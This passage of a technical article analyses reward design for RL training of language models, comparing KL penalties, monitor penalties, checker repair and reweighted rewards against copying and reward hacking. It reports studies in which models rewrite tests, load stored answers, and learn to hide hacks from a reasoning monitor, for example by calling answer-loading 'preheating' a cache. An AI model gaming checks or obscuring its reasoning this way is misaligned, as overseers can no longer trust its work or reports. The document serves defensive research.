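J(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

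where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Now define another policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for R(y) in the first formula cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

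If one output earns Δ more reward than another, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the ratio of their original probabilities by exp(Δ/β). Suppose a model copies 5% of the time before training, its other outputs all earn the same reward, and a copy earns 0.2 more. With β = 0.04, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. The ratio of copies to other outputs rises from 5/95 to about 7.8, so the optimal policy copies 89% of the time.

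| KL weight β | Copying at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.9% |
| 0.04 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 8% |

To keep copying below 10%, the designer would need a β of at least 0.27. But the same formula applies to correct answers, so if they began at 5% and had a reward 0.2 higher than everything else, that β would also keep them below 10%.

A heavy KL penalty can even preserve an existing tendency to copy. Suppose the designer adds a copy penalty, so that copies earn 0.1 less than other outputs. The optimal share of copies falls from 5% to 0.4% with β = 0.04, but only to 3.9% with β = 0.4.

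The formula uses raw rewards, while GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.1, a difference of 0.2 becomes 2, and a β of 0.04 is only as restrictive as a β of 0.004 in the formula. However, training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. In the document-based experiments, a β of 0.04 kept one model's copying at its starting level.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tested a KL penalty against other forms of reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 programming tasks with flawed checkers, including some where the program could read a file containing the expected answers. Without any protection, hacking took hold at step 72 of 160. A penalty with a β of 0.05 delayed this to step 83, but about two-thirds of the outputs over the last ten steps were hacks in both runs.

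### Penalizing or discarding what a monitor flags

Software can detect an exact copy without error, but detecting disguised copies and most other exploits requires a monitor such as a language model judge, which can make mistakes.

One set of experiments compared two uses of such a monitor, again with Qwen3-4B. The programming problems had a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that tested it. The model almost never used this loophole before training, but used it in about 79% of its answers after 200 steps of GRPO. The researchers then tried penalizing the outputs that the monitor flagged and, separately, discarding them so that they didn't affect the update.

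With a monitor that made no errors, penalties held the hacking rate near zero and discarding held it at 0.9%. Discarding is weaker because it doesn't discourage the exploit. The model still wrote its own test functions alongside its answers, a related behavior that the monitor flagged only when the answer was wrong.

When the monitor made mistakes, models trained by discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy. However, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding, compared with one with penalties.

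A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would prevent hacking. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it still flagged roughly 85–95% of the hacks, so its penalties gave some protection. The judge also penalized many honest answers, and the model learned less programming.

The one failed run with penalties shows how to calculate the size a penalty needs. The monitor caught nine hacks in ten. A hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if it was caught, while an honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. On average a hack therefore earned

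0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This was still more than an honest failure. In general, if an undetected exploit earns r, an honest failure earns f and the monitor catches a share d of exploits, the penalty has to exceed

(r − f) / d

Here that is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33, and the actual penalty was 3. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have increased the penalty for each false alarm. The same calculation applies to a copy detector. If it catches half of all copies and a copy scores 0.22 more than a failed attempt, the penalty has to exceed 0.44.

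This assumes that d stays fixed. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can make a model better at evading the monitor, so that more training makes it less safe. His analysis concerns agents that break safety rules, but the same argument applies to changing one cell to escape an exact-match penalty, because this reduces the detection rate for that kind of copy to zero.

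In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) adapted the same loophole to test a penalty based on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed mainly in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They then averaged the differences in activations between paired sentences to get a "shortcut" direction.

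During training, they measured how strongly each output's activations pointed in that direction. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an output exceeds its group's average. Outputs above the average received one of two reduced rewards:

additive: R − αz

multiplicative: R × (1 − α · σ(z))

The logistic function σ(z) is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. The software applies the penalty before GRPO calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, so the penalty directly affects the advantages. The table shows results with α = 2.

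| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With loophole, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| With loophole, additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| With loophole, multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Without loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The reward values explain much of the gap between the two penalties. A successful hack earned 3.5, and a wrong program that compiled earned 0.5. At z = 1, the additive penalty reduces the hack's reward to 1.5, still well above 0.5, while the multiplicative penalty reduces it to −1.6. With α = 1, the multiplicative penalty would leave 0.94, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time at that setting. A penalty may have little effect if it leaves the exploit with even a slightly higher reward than failure.

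In both models, hacking also declined before it became dominant. Early attempts to rewrite the tests mostly failed, and the models turned to solving the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, with a method that worked. Wu and Tang made the models return to hacking sooner by limiting how many correct answers could count toward each update. When the problems were easier, one model never returned to it. Copying that declines early in training therefore may not stay low, especially if correct answers are rare.

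### When the penalty reaches the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some describe the exploit they are about to use. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch exploits that are hard to see in the answer. But if training lowers the reward when the monitor flags an exploit, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the exploit or by no longer mentioning it.

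Lu and colleagues penalized hacks caught by a language model judge that read both the reasoning and the code. By about step 67, the judge was catching fewer than 1% of the hacks. In one example, the trained model planned to load the stored test answers and described this as "preheating" a cache. Hacks made up 39.6% of outputs over the whole run, slightly more than the 36.9% without any penalty. When the judge was given only the code, with the comments removed, hacks made up 0.25% of outputs.

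Google saw a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

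If the signs of hacking in the solutions give a fair count of the hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

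A copy penalty can usually avoid this problem, because the software only has to compare the input with the final answer. If the model writes in its reasoning that returning the grid unchanged is the safest choice, the designer can use that sentence as a warning instead of penalizing it. The role-playing system is an exception because its penalty applies to the reasoning. A model could respond by drafting the same line in different words.

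### Repairing the checker during training

Penalties and discarding leave the flaw in the checker, so the exploit still earns reward whenever the monitor misses it. Lu and colleagues fixed the flaws as the model found them. Their software checks each passing program for suspicious behavior, such as reading stored answers or editing the tests. If it finds any, a larger language model proposes a repair to the checker. The output that revealed the flaw keeps its reward, so training gives the model no incentive to hide the exploit.

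The software accepts a repair only if it passes three tests:

- the task description and the existing tests stay the same;
- the exploit now fails;
- known good solutions still pass.

The last two tests protect valid solutions from false alarms. If the checks flag a valid solution by mistake, a repair would have to make that solution fail while letting other valid solutions pass, which is very hard without changing the task. The checks raised 448 such false alarms across two runs, and the software rejected every resulting repair.

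The table compares this method with the others. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the model truly solved in at least one of eight tries.

| Method | Hacks during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| KL penalty | 30.5% | 22.5% |
| Penalty from a judge reading reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a judge reading code only | 0.25% | 39.2% |
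| Penalty from checks on the running program | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Removing tasks with a flagged output | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Discarding flagged outputs | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repairing checkers before training | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repairing checkers during training | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repair reduced hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%, but good penalties and discarding did almost as well at this. Repair's main benefit was that the model learned more. The penalty based on checks of the running program denied the reward to more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, often because a correct program was too slow. Discarding left 18% of groups with no training signal, mostly on hard tasks where hacks had displaced real solutions. Removing whole tasks was worse still, because one false alarm could eliminate a task, and only five of the 256 were left by step 55.

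Repairs before training reached 192 of the 256 tasks, because the larger model could find a flaw in one task and apply the same fix to similar ones. They missed flaws that the model discovered only later. These results come from single runs with one small model, and the difference in solved tasks between repairing tasks during training and discarding them was barely statistically significant.

Repairing the checkers also worked better before a model had learned to hack than after. When the researchers repaired them for a model that had already learned to hack, hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, because the exploits no longer worked there. But on new tasks with unrepaired checkers, the model still hacked 85.7% of the time at the end of training.

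If the model copies expected answers from a file, the software can move the file out of its reach. In grid puzzles and molecule editing, the model copies the task itself, which the designer can't hide. The designer can instead change how the reward scores the parts of the input that were already right.

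## Reweighting the reward toward what had to change

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the state of text-based games after each action. A player might wash dishes or boil water, and the state lists every object and its properties, such as whether a plate is dirty. In more than 85% of the training examples, the action changed nothing, so a model could be right most of the time by always predicting no change.

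The researchers tried a reward that pays mainly for the properties that should change:

R = 0.1 × accuracy on all properties + 1 × accuracy on properties that should change + 0.2 × exact match

The last term counts only if the whole prediction is right. They chose the weights by intuition and did not tune them.

### The same weights on a grid

Suppose a designer used this formula for the 100-cell grid in which eight cells must change. An unchanged copy gets 92 cells right but none of the eight, so it earns 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092. A failed attempt that gets 70 cells right, including four of the eight, earns 0.07 + 0.5 = 0.57. The exact answer earns 1.3.

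In a group of three such attempts and one copy, the new weights reverse the advantages that per-cell accuracy gave, so the copy gets −1.73 and each attempt gets +0.58. Even an attempt that makes only one of the eight changes correctly scores about 0.2, which is higher than the copy.

The formula gives much less incentive to preserve cells that were already right. Correcting a wrong cell raises the reward by 0.126, while ruining a right one usually lowers it by 0.001. The reduction is large only for the first mistake in an otherwise perfect grid, which also loses the 0.2 for an exact match. The last column of the table shows the effect of doubling the weight on overall accuracy to 0.2.

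| Output | Per-cell accuracy | Published weights | Overall accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Every cell repainted at random (average) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Failed attempt, four of the eight changes right | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Seven of the eight changes right, nothing else touched | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| All eight changes right, the other 92 cells ruined | 0.08 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
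| Exact answer | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

With the published weights, repainting the whole grid at random scores higher than copying it. The puzzles use ten colors, so a random new color is right for one in nine of the cells that had to change, and the gain from those cells outweighs the loss of all 92 cells the copy got right. A grid with 92 ruined cells also scores higher than one with a single remaining error. Doubling the weight on overall accuracy ranks both pairs correctly, and the copy still scores far below a serious attempt. Unlike a heavy copy penalty, neither set of weights rewards the model for ruining a correct cell.

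### Results in the text games

Wu and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate 4,237 correct answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, all for cases in which something changed. Then they ran GRPO with either the weighted reward or a binary one, which gave 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 for anything else. The model listed only the changes, so returning an empty list was equivalent to copying the input.

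| Training | Unchanged cases | Changed cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| Imitation | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| Imitation, then binary reward | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| Imitation, then weighted reward | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

The weighted reward puts most of its weight on changes. Surprisingly, compared with the binary reward, it raised accuracy by ten points on unchanged cases but by only 0.66 points, or about eight test examples, on changed ones.

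The two runs used different data as well as different rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. To keep unchanged cases from dominating, the researchers removed most of them from the training set. For every 100 changed examples, they kept 40 unchanged ones with the binary reward but only 5 with the weighted reward. They found that adding unchanged examples improves accuracy on unchanged cases and lowers it on changed ones, so going from 40 to 5 should by itself have raised accuracy on changed cases. It barely rose, so the weights may have had no effect on those cases, or even done some harm. The weighted run did better on unchanged cases despite training on fewer of them, so the weighted reward probably helped there. Training with each reward on the same data would settle both points.

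Rebalancing the data is a separate remedy. On the original data, always answering "no change" would earn an average binary reward of more than 0.85. With 40 unchanged examples per 100 changed ones, it would earn 0.29. The advantages aren't computed from this average, but when "no change" is correct for fewer prompts, fewer updates make the model more likely to give that answer on other prompts. The drawback is that the model gets less practice at leaving inputs unchanged when it should.

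When GRPO began, the model had been trained to imitate only examples with changes, and it was wrong on 61% of the unchanged cases, where an empty list would normally have been right. Over-copying was therefore not its main problem. The experiment shows a model learning not to make unnecessary changes, but it doesn't show that reweighting the reward fixed a model that had settled on copying.

Overall accuracy can also hide copying in a test like this one. The figures in the table imply that about 59% of the test cases were unchanged, so a model that always answered "no change" would score about 59%, slightly more than the model trained with the binary reward. Only the separate figures for changed cases would show the difference between the two models.

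### Scoring only the difference

A designer can also leave the unchanged parts out of the score. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict how a web page changes after a click or some typing. The model listed the items that would appear, disappear or change, and the reward was the F1 score between its list and the true one. An item counted only if it matched exactly. If nothing changed, the correct answer was the single item "None".

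On the grid, this reward counts each altered cell as an item. An unchanged copy scores 0. Making seven of the eight required changes and no others scores 0.93. Making all eight but also changing the other 92 cells scores only 0.15, because 92 of the 100 changes are wrong. F1 therefore discourages unnecessary changes much more than the weighted formula does.

When something has to change, the reweighted reward gives a copy of the input 0, the lowest possible score, so a wrong guess can't score lower, however many cells it ruins. The model learns to leave the input alone from prompts where "None" is the right answer, because any predicted change then scores 0 and "None" scores 1. A training set without such prompts would teach the model always to change something.

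On the web pages, GRPO raised F1 from 49.94% to 65.11%. Precision rose from 48.99% to 72.77%, so the model predicted fewer changes that never happened. A web agent that used the model to preview its actions completed 14.29% of its tasks, up from 12.06%. The test set had only about 70 examples, and the researchers picked the version of the model that did best on it, so the gain in F1 may be somewhat inflated.

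The patch rewards that Wei and colleagues used for fixing software bugs work on the same principle, because an unchanged program contains no edits to match.

Even a reward that compares patches can give credit for copied text. A patch that replaces a line normally lists both the old line and the new one, and the old line comes straight from the input. If the model finds the right line but writes a wrong replacement, one of the two lines matches, so a reward that compares lines gives a score of 0.5. Standard patch formats also include three unchanged lines on each side of an edit. If the reward counts those too, seven of the eight lines match and the score rises to 0.88. A designer may want to give some credit for finding the fault, but should drop the surrounding lines before comparing.

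### Subtracting the copy score

Another idea is to reward only improvement over the input by subtracting the copy score c from every reward. A copy then gets 0, a worse output gets a negative reward, and a better one gets a positive reward.

In GRPO this has no effect at all. The copy score is the same for every output in a group, because they all answer the same prompt. Subtracting it from each reward R also lowers the group's mean by c and leaves the standard deviation alone:

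A = ((R − c) − (mean − c)) / standard deviation = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Dividing the result by 1 − c, to express it as a share of the possible improvement, cancels in the same way. In a group of three failed attempts and one copy, subtracting c = 0.92 lowers the copy's reward from 0.92 to 0 and the attempts' rewards from 0.70 to −0.22, but the copy's advantage is still +1.73.

Subtraction does change the update if it doesn't apply to every output. In the molecule reward that Lawrence and colleagues used, for example, exact copies earned a fixed −0.5, while valid, new molecules earned their gain over the starting molecule. Subtraction also matters in training methods that don't subtract a group average, because a copy then gets zero reward instead of a positive one.

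### Clipping at zero

The designer can make subtraction work in GRPO by replacing negative results with zero:

R′ = max(0, R − c)

Every output that is no better than the input now earns the same reward as a copy. The table shows a group with two failed attempts, one copy, and one output that corrects three of the eight wrong cells.

| Output | Score | Advantage after subtracting 0.92 | Clipped reward | Advantage after clipping |
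|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Failed attempt | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Copy | 0.92 | +0.87 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Three cells corrected | 0.95 | +1.12 | 0.03 | +1.73 |

Clipping makes the update reinforce only the improvement, whereas the unclipped reward reinforces the copy almost as strongly. In a group containing only failed attempts and copies, every clipped reward is zero, so GRPO no longer moves the policy toward copying.

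Clipping makes the reward signal sparser. If 5% of a model's outputs beat the copy, only 34% of groups of eight contain such an output, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Groups of sixteen raise this to 56%. Clipping also gives the same reward to an attempt that ruins one cell and an attempt that ruins thirty. Unlike a pass/fail reward, though, it still gives credit for partial corrections that beat the copy.

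The code-repair reward in *Nemotron-Cascade* uses a similar but cruder method, with one cutoff for all prompts. It sets patch similarities below 0.5 to zero. This helped with textual similarity but not when a language model judged whether two patches meant the same thing, because that judge's low scores were still informative. A designer should therefore check whether low scores are informative before clipping them.

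### When a plain similarity reward is enough

Some similarity rewards reduce copying without reweighting. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to predict video of a robot arm, seven frames at a time. About 20% of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before, and after ordinary training the model repeated frames in 48.6% of its predictions. They then trained it using GRPO with a reward based only on how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, and the repetition rate fell to 9.9%.

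Copying faded because repeated frames were already worse on average than genuine predictions. When the researchers made the original model retry until it produced a prediction without repetition, the average error fell from 0.659 to 0.593. About half of the model's outputs were genuine, so most groups probably contained something better than a copy. GRPO lowered the error further, to 0.486, so it improved the predictions as well as removing the repeats. In the grid example, where a copy outscores a failed attempt, the same kind of reward encourages copying.

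### Paying once for each step of progress

Agents that edit a grid in several steps can earn a reward after each one. Aadam, Verma and Abdel-Mottaleb (2026), in *JaxARC*, describe a fast training environment for ARC puzzles whose reward combines four parts:

- the change in similarity to the target after each edit;
- a bonus for submitting a perfect grid;
- a small cost for every step;
- a penalty for submitting an unsolved grid.

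If the agent starts from the input grid and corrects three cells, the step rewards add up to 0.03. If it submits the input without editing it, they add up to zero and the agent receives the penalty. The step rewards sum to the final similarity minus the starting similarity, so over a whole episode they have the same effect as subtracting the copy score. They also give separate credit for each edit, if the training method uses it. The bonus and the penalty distinguish a solved grid from any unsolved one.

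The sum works out this way only if a harmful edit loses as much as the matching repair gains. If the reward ignored harmful edits, an agent could repeatedly ruin and restore a cell, collecting 0.01 each time, like the boat that circled for the same items. Aadam and colleagues report the speed of their environment but no trained agents, so the effect of this reward on copying is untested.

Rewarding similarity to a successful example can also reward the same kind of circling. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, trained models on simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. When an agent does most of a task correctly and then fails, ordinary training treats all its steps as bad. Their method, SCPO, compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of a successful attempt from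 the same group and gives extra credit for close matches.

A step earns credit only if it matches a part of the successful attempt that comes later than any part already credited. Suppose the successful agent opened the fridge, took an apple and heated it. A failed agent that opens the fridge four times earns credit only once. To earn more, it has to take the apple. The credit affects only how individual steps are compared and never makes a failed attempt count as a success.

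With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO completed 93.7% of the tasks, compared with 86.7% for the method it builds on. When Xu and colleagues let the same part of the reference earn credit repeatedly, success fell to 90.1%. The loss was concentrated in harder tasks, such as those that require placing two objects, where success fell from 90.9% to 77.8%. These are averages of three runs, and SCPO's overall score varied by about four points between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

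The order in which steps received credit mattered about as much. When the software processed the failed steps in the order they happened, success was 90.4%. The researchers explain that early steps are mostly routine navigation, shared by nearly every attempt, and that they used up credit that should have gone to more informative steps. These routine steps resemble grid cells that were correct from the start.

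SCPO needs at least one successful attempt in the group, so it can't help when every attempt fails. It also didn't clearly improve results in preliminary tests on math and code, where a wrong step can look almost identical to a right one.

### Requiring a repair that breaks nothing

Tests can measure improvement more directly than similarity, and Masud and colleagues prefer them for any repair that can be tested. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses two rewards that are both zero if the model returns the faulty program unchanged.

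In the first round, the model sees a faulty program and one test that the program fails. The reward is 1 if the new version passes that test and still passes every test the old version passed, including hidden ones. Otherwise it is 0. Returning the program unchanged earns 0 because it still fails the given test.

In the second round, a repair that breaks any previously passing test still earns 0. Any other repair earns 0.1 for each hidden test it newly passes, up to a total of 1, plus another 1 if it passes all the hidden tests. The table applies these rules to a program that passes 12 of 20 hidden tests.

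| Returned program | Share of tests passed | Second-round reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0 |
| Three more tests pass, none break | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Seven more tests pass, one breaks | 0.90 | 0 |
| All tests pass | 1.00 | 1.8 |

Giving zero reward to any repair that breaks a test is a form of clipping. Without it, counting newly passed tests and subtracting newly failed ones would only shift the total by a constant, which has no effect in GRPO. The rule is strict, because a repair that fixes seven tests and breaks one earns no more than a copy, but it protects working code far better than the 0.001 per cell in the weighted grid reward.

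In the second round, if the supplied program already passes every hidden test, returning it unchanged earns a reward of 1, so the model has no reason to change it. A program that needs no repair can appear in this round because a model writes the tests that guide it, and some of those tests expect the wrong output.

In the first round, a model could still earn the full reward with a lookup table. A program that stored the right answer for the one failing test and otherwise behaved as before would fix that test and break nothing. The second round prevents this, because passing the test shown to the model earns no reward by itself.

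A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 34.66% of competitive programming problems across four collections, 40% to 50% more than the strongest competing methods achieved with the same starting model. The system also includes training to predict program outputs and a model that writes new tests, so the result can't be credited to the repair rewards alone.

### Paying for copying from the right place

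Copying is sometimes part of doing the task well. A model that reasons about a long document may need to write out the relevant sentences before it can use them. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, designed a reward called GEAR that pays for copying relevant evidence and charges for copying anything else:

R = correct answer + 0.1 × overlap with evidence − 0.3 × overlap with other text

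The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the model's reasoning that also appear in the part of the prompt being compared. The penalty excludes sequences that appear in both the evidence and the other text. A correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so copying can never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

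The copying that GEAR targets doesn't seem to have come from a reward that encouraged it. Fang and colleagues found it in seven existing models before they trained anything. On arithmetic problems hidden in long texts, the models copied more as the texts got longer. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, overlap with the prompt rose from 41.5% at 8,000 tokens to 70.8% at 64,000. Claude Opus 4.5 copied least, with overlap rising from 20.0% to 29.7%. The researchers attribute the copying to weak grounding, meaning that the models fail to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones and copy both. In one case, a model asked to find the most frequent words in a text copied the text until it ran out of tokens and never answered.

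Heavy copying also correlated with wrong answers. When less than 40% of DeepSeek-V3.2's ten-token sequences came from the prompt, it solved 55–64% of the problems with about 21,000 tokens of reasoning. At higher levels of copying, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens. The pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it, but confusion could still cause both the copying and the errors.

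The researchers then trained three Qwen3.5 models with a method closely related to GRPO. The table shows how much the 35-billion-parameter model copied on two tests.

| Reward | Ruler: overlap | Ruler: reasoning tokens | LongBench-v2: overlap | LongBench-v2: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9% | 4,290 | 24.9% | 5,657 |
| Correct answers only | 35.7% | 2,808 | 27.2% | 4,677 |
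| Correct answers and evidence | 36.6% | 5,727 | 28.5% | 6,833 |
| Full GEAR | 27.0% | 2,066 | 22.6% | 3,989 |

Rewarding only correct answers left the share of copied text roughly unchanged, which fits the view that the reward was not the source of the copying. Rewarding evidence without penalizing other text encouraged copying. The share rose only slightly, but the reasoning on Ruler became twice as long, so the amount of copied text roughly doubled.

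Both terms were necessary for better answers. The next table gives average scores for the nine-billion-parameter model on four tests.

| Weight on evidence | Charge for other text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 73.4 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 78.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 81.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 78.6 |

Using only the penalty for irrelevant text hurt performance the most. Fang and colleagues explain that it discouraged the model from engaging with the prompt, much as a copy penalty led one model to refuse questions about documents. With both terms at their best weights, the model scored 2.8 points higher than with the plain reward, and 4.6 points higher on documents of up to 128,000 tokens, four times longer than any it had trained on.

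GEAR needs training questions whose designer knows where the evidence is. The researchers got 2,000 of their 3,200 questions from programs that generate puzzles and record the relevant sentences. For each of the other 1,200, they chose one to three short passages from a real document and had a language model write a question about them.

The evidence term can also be exploited, because it counts every match. A model that wrote out the same relevant sentence fifty times would have an overlap close to 100%, which may be one reason the reasoning grew so long when nothing offset this term. *RecaLLM* (2026) uses a similar reward but counts only the best quotation of each relevant passage, so repeating a quotation doesn't raise the reward. It scores each quotation by F1 over characters, so quoting a 1,000-character passage exactly scores 1, while quoting the whole 100,000-character document that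 contains it scores about 0.02.
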